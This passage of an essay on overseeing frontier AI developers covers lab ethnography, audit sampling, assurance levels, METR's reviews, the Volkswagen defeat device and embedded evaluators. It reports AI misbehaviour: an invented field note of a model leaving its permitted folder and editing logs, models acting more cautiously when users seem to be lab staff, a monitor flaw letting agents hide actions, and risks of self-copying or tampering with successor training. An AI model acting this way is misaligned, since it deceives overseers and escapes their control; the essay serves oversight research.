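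Within a decade, the laboratory went from insisting that tests were essential to insisting that it could do without them. Money may explain much of this. At a two-day meeting in 1993, one of the directors of the weapons laboratories offered to manage without tests if the laboratories kept the same resources. But Gusterson could also describe how the staff came to agree with the new position, and he heard doubts that they were reluctant to voice in public. A senior designer told him in 1995 that an inexperienced colleague with a computer simulation was like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced of his own good judgement. Gusterson did not attend the 1993 meeting, and the ten attendees he has interviewed gave differing accounts of it.

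Gusterson's other evidence included a blues ballad that a group of weapons designers sang for him, about looking for a beloved weapon in Amarillo, the Texas city near the plant that dismantles American warheads. Gusterson (2005) thinks the song captures how their science had matured and withered at the same time. According to the University of California Press, he also found that many of the scientists were Christians convinced that their work was moral, and that some were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War.

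Karen Ho, then a graduate student at Princeton, got into Wall Street by taking a job at Bankers Trust, a New York bank, in 1996. She lost the job the next year when the bank eliminated her group. She treated it mainly as preparation for returning as a researcher in 1998 and 1999, when she interviewed about 100 people from several banks, reaching many of them through former colleagues and university contacts.

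In *Liquidated* (2009), Ho describes bankers who expected to lose their own jobs at short notice and took this as proof that their industry responded efficiently to the market. They then recommended the same treatment for the companies they advised. In a bank's written advice, the justification for layoffs would be the benefit to shareholders, and a reader could not tell how closely the advice resembled the bankers' own working lives. Ho also discusses a competing explanation, that bankers recommended layoffs because they earned bonuses from the deals that led to them.

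Diana Forsythe studied AI builders from the 1980s until her death in 1997, partly as an employee of the laboratories she observed. The builders were working on expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement. When she asked what their work consisted of, they described writing programs and solving problems. But she saw them spend much of the day in meetings, answering messages and keeping the laboratory running, none of which they counted as real work. She argued that they simplified other people's work in the same way, treating a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules in one person's head and overlooking what the specialist picked up from colleagues and circumstances.

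Staff at a frontier developer might leave similar things out when they describe a release decision. They could honestly list the tests and the approval meeting without mentioning that two managers had settled the matter in a conversation the night before.

### Studies of AI safety work in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers have watched AI safety work as it happens. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of responsible AI and found only three that used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes and questions people as they work. They say OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind need study, and recommend long-term and ethnographic research, but add that access to staff remains a significant constraint.

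*Whose Safety?* (2026) classifies 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and finds that about 1% study people. Its sample comes from conferences and journals on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, so it would miss an ethnography in an anthropology journal. The result still suggests that the field learns about safety mostly by measuring models.

Existing ethnographic work covers other parts of AI. The small team in *Key Considerations* was evaluating its own system and had no decision to make about a frontier model. An earlier ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined the AI safety community through its online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), that study found a close-knit network with shared jargon and a risk that everyone would come to think alike. This is useful background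 on the people who fill many safety jobs, but it doesn't show what they do when a launch date is near.

Other researchers have turned to interviews because the work they study is confidential. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) is based on 22 interviews about red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It explains that companies do much of this work confidentially and that academic projects are usually confidential until publication.

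More ethnographic research may be coming from Spencer Kaplan, a doctoral candidate in anthropology at Yale who studies AI workers and is featured in Marketplace's *Inside the mindset of AI safety workers* (2026). The journalist Jasmine Sun told Zershaaneh Qureshi about a man who thought superintelligent AIs deserved a future more than humans did, though she does not think this view is common inside the laboratories. An ethnographer who spent long enough in a laboratory could check how common it is there and whether it affects any decisions.

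No one appears to have published an ethnography of a frontier developer deciding whether to release a model, and researchers have no public archive like the one Vaughan used to study NASA.

### What a fieldworker would record

A fieldworker can't attend every meeting at a company with thousands of staff, but they can follow a single test result from the person who ran the test to the people who decide on the release.

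| What to observe | What to write down | Why the company's records may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Launch-review meetings | Who speaks, for how long, and which question ends the discussion | Minutes may contain only the decision |
| A worrying result on its way up | The wording of each draft, and who changed it | The final slide has only the last wording |
| Invitations | Who attends, who stops coming, and who arranged that | An organisation chart doesn't reveal who was there |
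| Jokes | The exact words, who laughs and who doesn't | Nobody puts a joke in the minutes |
| Deadlines | Which dates move and which stay fixed | A new schedule replaces the old one |

Jokes are worth recording because they let people mention a danger without having to do anything about it. The following field note is invented. The initials are codes, and the fieldworker keeps the list of real names elsewhere.

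> At Tuesday's 14:00 launch review, eleven people are at the table and three are on video. T., who manages the testers, presents the safety results. R., who ran the tests, is not here. On Friday R. showed me her draft, which read, "Left the permitted folder in 7 of 200 runs. In 2 of these it edited the log afterwards." Today's slide reads, "Occasional scope deviations (3.5%). Mitigations in progress," and doesn't mention the log. V. (product) asks whether 3.5% is good. T. answers, "Better than last time," and nobody asks what last time was. Someone on video says, "At least it tidies up after itself," and four or five people laugh. T. looks at his laptop. M., who chairs, asks, "Does anything here block the 14th?" After about four seconds of silence, T. says, "Not block, no." Safety took 6 minutes and pricing took 25. I still need to find out who wrote the slide, when the 14th became fixed,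 and whether anyone invited R. I was pleased that T. had saved me a seat, and I need to watch that reaction.

The official minutes of this meeting might accurately read "Safety: no blocking issues". The note also shows that the most alarming part of R.'s result, the edited logs, disappeared between Friday and Tuesday. The joke suggests that the person on video knew about the logs anyway, and perhaps some of those who laughed did too. If so, they knew of a possible attempt to hide something and did not raise it as a reason to wait, so the slide's omission was only part of the problem.

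There may be an innocent explanation. Someone may have found over the weekend that the model was deleting temporary files, as its instructions allowed, and the joke may have referred to that. M. may also have read R.'s full report before the meeting. The fieldworker should ask R. and T. separately what happened to the second sentence, and collect every version of the slide.

The claim "better than last time" also needs checking. If the previous model had left the folder in 9 of 200 runs, the difference could easily be chance. M.'s question also made the launch the default, so anyone with a concern had to argue for stopping it, as Thiokol's engineers did in 1986. But this is only one meeting, and the fieldworker would have much better evidence of production pressure if the same question ended the safety discussion at most reviews over a year and the launch date never moved.

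### Access and consent

Access usually comes in stages. In 1988 Robert Rubinstein began studying United Nations peacekeeping, including a group of military observers based in Cairo. He had met the mission's chief of staff at a conference, and believes he could not have done the research without support from someone at that level. The group let him do his research informally but would not let him travel in its vehicles. For about six weeks, the bar was the only room at its headquarters he could use freely, and he spent four or five hours a day there, four days a week. He could not buy anyone a coffee, because the bar accepted only vouchers reserved for staff and associate members.

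During those 100 hours or so, the officers got used to him, and he found common ground with some of them over computers and guitars. Rubinstein writes that the travel restriction largely disappeared in practice. People may behave carefully in front of a new observer, but they find this hard to keep up for months.

A fieldworker who also has a job is less conspicuous. *Teaching and Learning Ethnography for Software Engineering Contexts* (2024) suggests joining a project as a new member or apprentice. One researcher who lacked the mathematics to work on a program for modelling hydraulic systems documented its design instead. At a frontier developer, a fieldworker might help organise meetings. Letting them write the official minutes would be unwise, because they would be creating the record they were supposed to examine.

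A company that grants a researcher access can also withdraw it. In an essay for the Society for Medical Anthropology, an ethnographer who was also on the staff of a medical trial describes knowing that "one false move could mean being cut off". A researcher in that position may start to avoid awkward questions. The best protection is a written agreement, signed before the work starts, that fixes the length of the stay, lists the only grounds for removal and lets the researcher keep their notes if the company ends the project early. The researcher should also log every meeting they were not allowed to attend and publish a summary of these refusals.

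A company under political or legal pressure may refuse such terms. *Rethinking Access*, by Müftüoğlu, Knudsen and colleagues, links the barriers at energy companies partly to demands from politicians and civil society. Frontier developers are in a similar position. If a company refuses, researchers can still meet its staff outside the workplace, as Gusterson did.

The fieldworker needs consent from the staff as well as permission from the chief executive. Junior employees may find it hard to refuse an observer whom their manager has welcomed, so the fieldworker should ask each person in private, never tell managers who declined, and let people withdraw later. If one person in a meeting of 14 declines, the fieldworker can stay but leave that person's words and actions out of the notes. Staff also need to know in advance what the fieldworker will do after discovering an immediate danger. Secret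 fieldwork would avoid refusals, but it would deceive everyone involved and probably break the fieldworker's employment contract.

### Growing loyalty to the hosts

Ethnographers often come to like the people they study. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) recounts that Gusterson began as a peace activist and was struck by how much he liked a Livermore scientist he had debated. This sympathy probably helped him, since people rarely confide in someone who despises them. He still questioned their claims. Years later, after seeing a banner at the laboratory declaring the programme that replaced nuclear tests a success, he asked how anyone could know that it had worked.

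Loyalty can still affect what a researcher notices. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked for Xerox for about two decades, compares researchers inside companies with reporters who travel with an army. In *Consuming Anthropology*, she describes the argument over such reporters as one that sets their unprecedented access against its effect on their reporting. Bank regulators have the same worry about examiners who work inside banks.

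Self-interest can add to the problem. Forsythe points out in *Ethics and Politics of Studying Up in Technoscience* that traditional ethnography assumed people in the field had no influence over the researcher's career at home. Scientists under study often do have such influence, because they may advise funders, review journal articles or offer the researcher a job. Frontier developers pay far more than universities do, so a fieldworker should take no money or shares from the company and should agree not to work there for some years afterwards.

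Other remedies concern the fieldwork itself. The fieldworker can leave the site every few weeks and have a colleague with no ties to the company read the notes to check which questions have stopped appearing. Writing down early what would be alarming makes it harder to excuse later. The line about the saved seat in the invented note also helps, because it lets whoever analyses the note see that the fieldworker had a reason to go easy on T. So does spending time with the company's critics. Gusterson studied anti-nuclear protesters as well as the weapons scientists, and found the two groups surprisingly similar.

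### Confidentiality, a single site and slow publication

Field notes contain far more identifying detail than a finished report. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), an interview study in a small specialist field, identifies its participants by letters and describes even technologies and locations in general terms. Colleagues might still recognise R. from the test she ran. The company may reasonably ask to check a draft for security secrets and factual errors. Its agreement with the researcher should limit the review to those, and the researcher should publish the number of passages removed and the reason for each.

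Courts may be able to obtain the notes too. In 2011 American prosecutors, acting on a British request, subpoenaed confidential interviews that Boston College had recorded with former members of Northern Irish paramilitary groups, and the college eventually had to hand some of them over. Now that California is suing OpenAI, a fieldworker there could not promise that their notes would stay private. They can limit the harm by recording no real names and destroying the list of codes once they no longer need it, unless a court has already asked for it.

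Most ethnographers know one place well, and that place may not be typical. A team that admits an observer may be unusually confident in its own conduct. Ho reduced this problem by interviewing people at banks where she had never worked. A fieldworker at one developer could turn their findings into specific questions for other developers, such as whether the people who run the tests attend the release review, and check the answers through surveys or audits.

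Studies of this kind take years to publish. Gusterson's book came out in 1996, nine years after he arrived in Livermore, and Ho's appeared ten years after she finished her fieldwork. At Gusterson's pace, a study that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would appear in 2031. Even Vendrov, who had no academic schedule to follow, published his recollections more than three years after the events. A fieldworker could publish interim findings every few months, but early publication makes it easier for colleagues to work out who said what. One compromise is to report patterns early, such as how often testers attended launch reviews, and withhold quotations and scenes until the people involved have changed jobs.

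## Auditing with the developer's consent

An auditor can ask for records of past events, whereas an ethnographer has to wait for things to happen. An audit usually takes weeks or months, and the developer agrees to it in a contract that sets out what the auditor may see and publish. The developer's consent gives the auditor evidence that other outsiders can't get, but it also lets the developer influence the findings, most easily by choosing which records to hand over.

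### From scope to report

The contract first sets the scope, meaning the systems, risks and period the auditor will examine. For the hypothetical claim that every model passed a release gate before internal use, the scope might be every model that staff used in the past year, including those the company never released. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope can let a company technically meet a commitment while serious risks go unexamined. They want auditors to be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected.

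The auditor then writes down the criteria for what evidence would be good enough. These can come from the law, industry standards or the company's own safety framework. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported in September 2026 that no standard yet existed for a rigorous audit of frontier AI. Until one exists, auditors have to write many of their own criteria. Brundage and colleagues recommend setting the questions, measures and pass marks before the results are known.

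Auditors' access can vary in how much of the model they can examine, which documents they can read, whom they can talk to and how long they have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send requests and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the evaluator can see all of the internals and retrain the model. Evaluators often have little time, whatever their level of access. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

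An auditor who tests a model through the developer's own service reveals the test questions, and the developer could train later models to pass them. But developers almost never give outsiders a copy of the model. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a solution that AVERI and Google tried in the summer of 2026. They put an encrypted model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and encrypted questions into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that ran only after both sides had agreed. The enclave hid the questions from Google and the model from AVERI. However, AVERI could not inspect all of the code, and the enclave was verified by Google's own services. The test also used a model small enough to run on a single chip.

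Once auditors have access, they choose which records to check. They repeat some of the company's evaluations to see whether they get the same results, run new ones, and confirm that the version they tested is the one in use. Interviews help them interpret what they find. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

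The company then reads a draft so that it can correct factual errors and supply evidence the auditor missed. Reading the draft also gives the company a chance to argue for a softer conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to document the company's responses, and arbitration to resolve disputes the two sides can't settle.

The final report states the audit's scope, its conclusions, the reasoning behind them and how much confidence they deserve. It also lists anything the auditor left out and explains whether that was for lack of time or because the company refused access. The board and executives can read the full text, while the public gets a redacted version or a summary. Because AI systems change often, the report should name the changes that would invalidate its conclusions, such as connecting the model to a new tool.

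### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can distinguish such audits. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | Organisational methods | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
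| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model; written statements from the company; a few internal documents | Reading the documents; interviewing key staff about who reports to whom | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
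| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; decision records; past incidents; samples of training and test logs | Checking release checklists, escalation logs and decisions; interviewing staff from several departments about practice | Negligence; selective reporting of results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
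| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any process or decision; internal messages about safety | Reviewing major decisions as they happen; assessing safety culture | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams; logs that reveal tampering; inspections at short notice | Unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in encryption | Several million dollars a year |

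An AAL-1 audit relies heavily on what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. Only the top two levels are designed to deal with a dishonest company.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. As of late 2026, no auditor appears to have publicly described an audit as AAL-2. The forecast was about readiness, so a lack of completed audits doesn't refute it. But the forecast depended on better ways to protect company secrets and on agreed methods, and neither is in place. The enclave pilot was a start on protecting secrets, but it used a small model. AAL-3 by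 early 2027 now looks unlikely, since it would require a developer to let auditors examine any decision they chose.

### Auditing decisions

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments focused much more on models than on how companies govern risk. An audit of decisions fills that gap by checking whether the company followed its own process and whether that process could have stopped a decision.

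The auditor has to work in two directions, which financial auditors call vouching and tracing. In vouching, a financial auditor starts from an entry in the books and looks for the evidence for it. At an AI developer, the auditor starts from an approved release and looks for the tests and reasons that supported it. In tracing, the auditor starts from a worrying test result or an access log and checks whether it reached the people making the decisions. Vouching can expose an approval that had no support, but the auditor needs tracing to find a model that staff used without approval.

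A release checklist is a good place to start. The auditor opens the test behind each tick and compares its date and model version with those on the checklist. If someone ticked 30 items within two minutes, they may have filled in the form afterwards, or they may have been recording results colleagues gathered over several weeks. The test dates would help to show which happened.

An escalation log lists the concerns that staff passed to someone more senior. The auditor notes how long each one waited, who answered it and whether the release changed as a result. A short or empty log could mean that little went wrong or that staff seldom used it. To find out, the auditor can check how many of the ten worst test results from the same period appear in the log.

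Each exception needs a reason, a named approver and an end date. The auditor should look for any that recur from one release to the next, as NASA's waivers did, and ask to see the exception requests that the company refused.

Minutes are most useful when read alongside the papers circulated before the meeting. If the papers raise a problem that the minutes don't mention, the auditor asks those present what happened to it. The auditor should also request messages from the days before the decision.

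Interviews then help the auditor compare practice with policy. A good technique is to have someone who worked on a recent release go through it step by step on their own screen, without the policy in front of them. For example, a policy might require the head of security to approve every internal release, but she explains that her deputy approves the small ones, and nobody has defined "small". The arrangement may be safe, but the company can't truthfully say that she approves every release, and the auditor now knows to examine the releases her deputy approved.

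MINT Lab reports that in July 2026 Apollo Research proposed outside reviews of how developers respond to warning signs during training. A team might see worrying reasoning in a half-trained model and correct it with examples of better reasoning. Each correction might be reasonable, but together they could teach the model to write reasoning that looks harmless, even if nobody intended that. To notice this, an auditor would need a record of every correction, what prompted it and what the team did next.

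### How many records to check

A large developer may make thousands of release decisions a year if it counts every internal version, so the auditor has to work from a sample. If 5% of decisions bypassed the gate, the chance that 30 randomly chosen records are all clean is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, which gives the auditor about a 79% chance of seeing at least one bypass. Raising that to 95% takes 59 records, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

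Rarer problems need larger samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bypass, an auditor needs a sample of about three divided by the bypass rate, so a rate of 1% requires about 300 records. A smaller sample is enough when it covers a large share of all the decisions. If five of 100 decisions bypassed the gate, the auditor needs only 45 records.

If all 59 records are clean, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of decisions bypassed the gate. At a company with 1,000 decisions, nearly 50 could still have bypassed it. Finding a single bypass among the 59 would give only a rough estimate of the true rate, which could be anything from well under 1% to about 9%.

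These calculations also assume that the auditor recognises every bypass they see. If they miss one in five, the chance of finding at least one in 30 records falls from 79% to 71%.

The calculations are invalid if the company picks the records. A company with 50 bypasses among 1,000 decisions could hand over 59 files, or even 590, with no bypasses in them. This can happen without dishonesty, because staff asked for "some examples" will tend to send the tidiest ones.

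An incomplete list causes a similar problem even when the auditor picks decisions at random. People who bypass a gate often don't fill in its form, so the decisions that matter most are the most likely to be missing. Suppose the company's register omits 40 of the 50 bypasses. It then holds 960 decisions, 10 of them bypasses, and a random sample of 59 has less than an even chance of including one, or no chance if all 50 are missing.

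The auditor can protect against this by checking the register against access logs and computing records, and adding any missing releases. The auditor should then draw the sample with random numbers and ask for the files at short notice, so that nobody has time to tidy them. Under ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, a financial auditor who can't examine a selected record, or find another way to check it, treats that record as a failure of the control. Without a rule like this, a company could improve its result by losing the worst files.

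The release of a company's most capable model matters far more than a minor update, but random sampling gives both the same chance of being checked. The auditor should therefore check all of the most important decisions and every exception, and sample the rest.

### METR's 2025 review of Anthropic

Brundage and colleagues counted METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of taking harmful actions on their own that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR began its official review on 20 August and published it on 28 October, concluding that the risk was low.

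Besides public test results, METR used three kinds of non-public evidence: existing internal material, written answers to its questions, and conversations with staff. The internal material included the full risk report, a critique of it by another Anthropic team, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 had not reached one of the company's danger thresholds.

Many of the questions were in an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's conclusions depended on. For example, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose during training. With a checklist like this, the auditor gets only the company's word, but the company has to commit to specific statements that the auditor can then test.

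Anthropic changed one answer after METR asked for details. It had first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a poor guide to what the model is doing. When Anthropic looked further, it found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and it revised parts of its report. This example shows why an auditor should follow up even when there is no reason to suspect dishonesty.

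METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers in its staff chat and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR interviewed only one person before publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is very weak evidence about a whole company.

METR also disclosed that it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models, and that it could not publish the answers to the checklist. Under their confidentiality agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. METR understood this as a check for secrets and says Anthropic changed nothing.

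Anthropic also asked METR to judge its redactions, including whether any affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions reasonable and confirmed that the public version marked each one. Readers therefore have some assurance about the redacted passages, because METR has read them.

The correction stage improved Anthropic's report. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. Anthropic addressed many of METR's points between the two versions, though some of the issues in the final version were new. But the public sees a stronger argument than the one Anthropic first made, and learns little about the faults Anthropic had missed on its own.

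### The Frontier Risk Report

A review of a company's report depends on the questions the company chose to answer. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR instead asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI the same questions. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and concerned AI agents that the companies use internally, in particular whether agents could operate without people's knowledge or permission.

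Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly research was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided what non-public information METR could disclose, it wrote the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the report as a whole.

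METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that assessing a company periodically is much more promising for this kind of risk than assessing one model when it goes on sale. That seems right, because staff may use a model for months before the public can, and some models are never released.

METR itself listed several weaknesses in the pilot. The most serious was that a company could withdraw for any reason, without METR telling the public, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether any others started and left. A company with a bad private report would have had the strongest reason to leave, so the published results could make the industry look better than it is. Naming every participant at the start would prevent this, though fewer companies might agree to take part.

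The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that this was a subjective judgement. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

METR also admits that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It offered silent exit partly for this reason, and it objected to relatively few redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although these are one of the main things an outsider would want.

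METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, so the influence it describes came from depending on the companies for access. METR stands by its conclusions, and an auditor who lists such compromises deserves more trust than one who claims to have made none. But readers can't check how much the omitted claims mattered.

METR's public accounts of the two exercises don't describe a random sample of release decisions. In both exercises, METR also relied on companies for information it could not fully check.

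### Volkswagen

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

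An auditor who checked Volkswagen's paperwork would have found genuine test results that met the standard. Repeating the laboratory test on any number of cars wouldn't have revealed the fraud, because the cars' software detected the test and produced the same result as a car that also complied on the road.

The cheating came to light because researchers measured the cars' emissions outside the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to fit portable instruments to three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. One trip covered nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle. The researchers had expected American diesels to be clean, but they reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta had exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and a Volkswagen Passat by 5 to 20 times. Both cars had passed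 in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit on the road, so neither the instruments nor diesel engines in general could explain the Volkswagens' results.

The outside researchers' road tests showed that something was wrong, but not that Volkswagen had cheated. The company blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. It took regulators with the power to block sales to get an explanation. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after they had refused to approve its models for the following year.

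Brundage spoke to Lawfare about how to make AI evaluations proof against deception, which Lawfare calls the "Volkswagen problem". A developer could give auditors a more cautious version of its model than the one it sells. Auditors could check for this by using the public product through ordinary customer accounts and comparing its answers with those of the audited version. At AAL-2, they would make this comparison statistically.

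An AI model might also behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it. In August 2026, the research group Transluce reported that models respond differently to the same task depending on who the user appears to be. Krywko writes that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to be more cautious with users who appeared to be employees of AI laboratories. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such sampling can't anticipate new problems. The objection is fair, but the Volkswagen road tests had the same limitation and were still worth doing.

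Models that only staff use are harder to check because outsiders can't try them. The auditor would have to sample logs of the models' ordinary work, and would need to know that the developer had neither chosen nor edited the logs.

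## Evaluators who work inside the company

One way to make sure that a developer hasn't hand-picked the logs is to give the examiner a login to fetch them directly. An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside the company for a period, with access to staff and internal systems. Like an ethnographer, the evaluator may stay for weeks or months, but they come to test particular safety claims and usually have the technical skill to run experiments on the company's models.

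### What a visitor can miss

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion shows how much a short visit depends on what the company hands over. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details.

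Three people on site for six days can do at most 18 person-days of work. Apollo Research is now sending six people to OpenAI for four months, which would be about 500 person-days if they all worked full-time.

A longer stay also lets an evaluator examine more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises the usual practice of testing a finished model shortly before release. Some of the worst dangers may arise earlier, while only staff are using the model. For example, it might set up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. Other risks depend on procedures, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs and how staff respond to alarms. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants the work, but the Hugging Face intrusion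 did happen during internal testing, so a check just before release would have come too late.

In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to attack the system it uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that nobody could have found by testing ChatGPT from outside and that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system.

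The two researchers needed only three weeks, though, and METR had completed a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic by March. A visitor can find a lot if the question is narrow and the access is good. A long stay is more useful for observing events nobody can schedule, such as an alarm at night or a dispute over a launch date.

### The September pledges and the dispute over publication

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training that produced them. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the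 same. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately asking for strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work, which would probably have discouraged other staff from speaking freely. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

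The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a third person told Reuters that what developers consider valuable intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. These replies don't rule out what the sources described. One source said that Anthropic's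 talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, so the sources and Anthropic may have been describing different dates or evaluators.

OpenAI's earlier terms restricted what evaluators could publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. For the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that OpenAI had redacted anything.

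### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It described the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of Anthropic's systems and the company's own. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

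METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may describe the nature of each redaction and say whether it considers the redaction justified.

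This agreement is in the highest of three tiers, and METR is so far the only evaluator there. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Readers of a favourable report on Anthropic therefore need to know which tier the evaluator was in, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable report from one in the lowest tier. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, with which it has other business, and is in early talks with several organisations, including Hugging Face.

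### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes four projects. A team from Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's alignment tests are. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

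The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's. It combines the parties' announcements with terms reported by Mother Jones, UA.News and CNA and quoted by Mowshowitz on thezvi. A dash marks a term that these accounts don't specify.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | — | — | — |
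| Duration | "Ongoing", according to Amodei's pledge | Four months | First phase covers one training run | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | — |
| Systems | Internal tools like those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Samples of saved versions, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records, all from that run | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety case documents | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform |
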